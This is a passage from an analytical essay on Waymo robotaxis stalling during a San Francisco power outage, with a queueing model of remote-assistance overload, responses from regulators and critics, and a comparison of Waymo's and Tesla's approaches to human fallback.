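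*SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes during the outage. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority refers to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure probably counts stops rather than separate cars, because Waymo had only about 1,000 cars in the city. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one at the substation where the outage began.

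Waymo's telephone line for emergency services was also overloaded. City dispatchers who needed the cars moved called it 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that one caller spent 53 minutes on hold.

Waymo says that the requests arrived, but too many came at once. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) quoted specialists who at first suspected that the cars had lost contact with their remote workers, because the power cut had also disrupted mobile networks. That evening the city's mayor called Waymo's chief executive and asked the company to take its cars off the road. Waymo paused the service until Sunday afternoon.

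### Why requests that arrive together overwhelm the staff

Queueing arithmetic shows how a team that is large enough on every ordinary day can be far too small in a blackout. The following illustration takes its fleet of 3,000 cars and its 70 remote workers on duty from figures Waymo published for February 2026. The other numbers are invented because Waymo has not disclosed how often its cars request help.

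Suppose that each request takes one minute of a worker's time, so the team can answer 70 a minute. On an ordinary day, each car sends an average of one request per 75 minutes of driving, or 40 a minute across the fleet. If the cars send requests independently, the number per minute has a standard deviation of only about √40, or 6. More than 70 requests would arrive in one minute only about once in four months, and the team would clear the excess almost immediately.

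Now suppose that 800 of the cars are in a blackout and each asks once in every five minutes of driving. Those cars alone would send 160 requests a minute, and the other 2,200 cars would add 29. The backlog grows by about 120 a minute at first. It then levels off, because a car that is waiting for an answer doesn't reach another dark signal. If R is the number of minutes that a car stands still for each request, the backlog stops growing when requests arrive as fast as the team can answer them:

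800 / (5 + R) + 2,200 / (75 + R) = 70

This gives an R of about 13 minutes.

| | Requests per minute if nobody had to wait | Answers possible per minute | Minutes stopped per request | Cars stopped at any moment, out of the 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 40 | 70 | 1 | 11 |
| Blackout | 189 | 70 | 13 | 575 |
| Blackout, twice the staff | 189 | 140 | 2 | 240 |
| Blackout, affected cars ask a fifth as often | 61 | 70 | 1 | 31 |

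This team has 75% more capacity than the average demand requires, which would seem generous if requests were independent. But the blackout gives 800 cars the same reason to request help at the same time, so their requests no longer average out. Doubling the staff helps considerably but still leaves almost a third of the affected cars stopped. Reducing how often the cars request help works better in this example and requires no extra staff.

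If the team answers requests in order of arrival, cars in other cities also wait 13 minutes, even though their streets are normal. Delays on real streets could be worse than in the model, where every car can move once it has its answer. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith points out that some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others. A worker may therefore have to answer one car before answering the car behind it helps. Smith suspects that companies are generally poor at sorting and assigning requests when they have more than their staff can handle, which could make delays spiral beyond what the shortage alone would cause. He wrote this before Waymo explained the event and labelled it as speculation.

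The surge in requests was itself a sign of the blackout. A hundred requests from neighbouring streets within a few minutes are strong evidence of a blackout, whereas one car hesitating at a dark traffic light is evidence about only that junction. A monitor that counted requests by district, much as a cumulative-sum test counts unusual images, could have alerted a manager early and prompted one decision for the whole area.

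### What Waymo changed, and what critics wanted

Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution during its early deployment and was now adapting them to the size of its fleet. It began giving every car information about regional power cuts so the cars could cross dark junctions "more decisively". According to SFCTA, by a city hearing in March 2026 Waymo had also given its emergency-line dispatchers more training and set up a triage system for urgent problems. The company apologised at the hearing.

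Outside critics mostly blamed how Waymo ran the service. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software fault. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars began to have trouble. Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA adviser, argued that the event showed a need to regulate how companies use remote assistance (Insurance Journal, *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025). She also argued that California loses power often enough for companies to plan for blackouts. Smart Cities Dive describes a proposal by legal scholars, written two months before the event, that regulators should require robotaxi companies to take part in simulated emergencies.

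Smith raises a more basic objection. A fully driverless car is supposed to bring itself to a safe state if nobody helps it, and the recent regulatory texts on leaving the operational design domain expect something similar. A car that pauses in a live traffic lane until a person answers arguably hasn't done that. Smith would put it in a lower category of automation that relies on a human as its fallback. This seems the strongest of the criticisms because it also applies on ordinary days, when the same pause at a junction goes unnoticed because the answer comes within seconds.

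### What is known about the remote workers

*Advice, not control* (Waymo, 2026) disclosed that about 70 remote workers are on duty worldwide at any time, or one for every 43 cars. When a car requests help, they give advice, which its software can reject. They don't drive the cars or watch them continuously. About half of the workers are in the Philippines and the rest are in Arizona and Michigan, according to *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (Axios, 2026).

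Waymo has been less open about the figures that would explain the blackout. At a January meeting with state regulators, it declined to say how many cars had stalled or to give a timeline, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). In March it would not tell the city when it would have enough staff to respond faster. For *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), the office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven self-driving companies how often their remote workers intervene, and all refused to answer. Without that number, nobody outside a company can check whether it has enough staff to handle a surge in requests for help.

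Markey's office focuses heavily on *latency*, the time a signal takes to travel between the car and the worker. Waymo reports a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. That difference could matter when a situation changes quickly, but it had little to do with the blackout. A two-minute wait for an answer is nearly 500 times as long as the 250-millisecond delay.

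The report also describes federal investigators' finding that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. The companies had all given assurances that their software would ignore dangerous advice. KnowNo's guarantee assumed that the person answers truthfully, but an honest remote worker can still be mistaken when judging a junction from a video feed, perhaps with hundreds of other cars waiting.

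### Opposite errors

Tesla's monitor apparently raised too few alarms, or raised them too late, while Waymo's cars raised more than people could handle. Lowering Tesla's threshold or raising one of Waymo's carries its own risks. A more sensitive Tesla monitor might warn so often in harmless haze that drivers learn to ignore it. Waymo's cars now presumably cross more dark junctions without a human check. Whether this is safe depends on how often the workers used to stop a car from doing something dangerous. If they nearly always replied "go ahead", the checks added little but delay. Waymo hasn't published how often workers stopped a car, and Tesla hasn't published its monitor's false alarms and misses, so outsiders can't calculate either system's alarm precision.

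The harms differed because the cars behaved differently when no person intervened. FSD kept driving at speed into glare or fog, so a missed warning could lead to a collision within seconds. Waymo's cars stopped, which protected their passengers but endangered people waiting for an ambulance. Stopping is a sensible fallback for one car, but it is hazardous when hundreds of cars stop on the same streets.

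The two systems also depend on people in different ways. Fog can affect hundreds of Teslas at once too, but each has its own driver, so no queue forms. That driver, however, may have stopped paying attention after many uneventful trips. Waymo's workers are on duty to answer requests, but they share their attention across the fleet. Testing one car with one attentive person would miss both problems. Tesla's tests need to include drivers who have come to rely on the system, and Waymo's need to include many cars in trouble at once.

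Waymo's remedy also makes its cars depend on a shared source of information. If they cross junctions with less caution whenever a central system reports a power cut, a wrong report could make all of them drive less safely at the same time. Before the change, a misjudgement at one dark signal would usually have affected only that junction.
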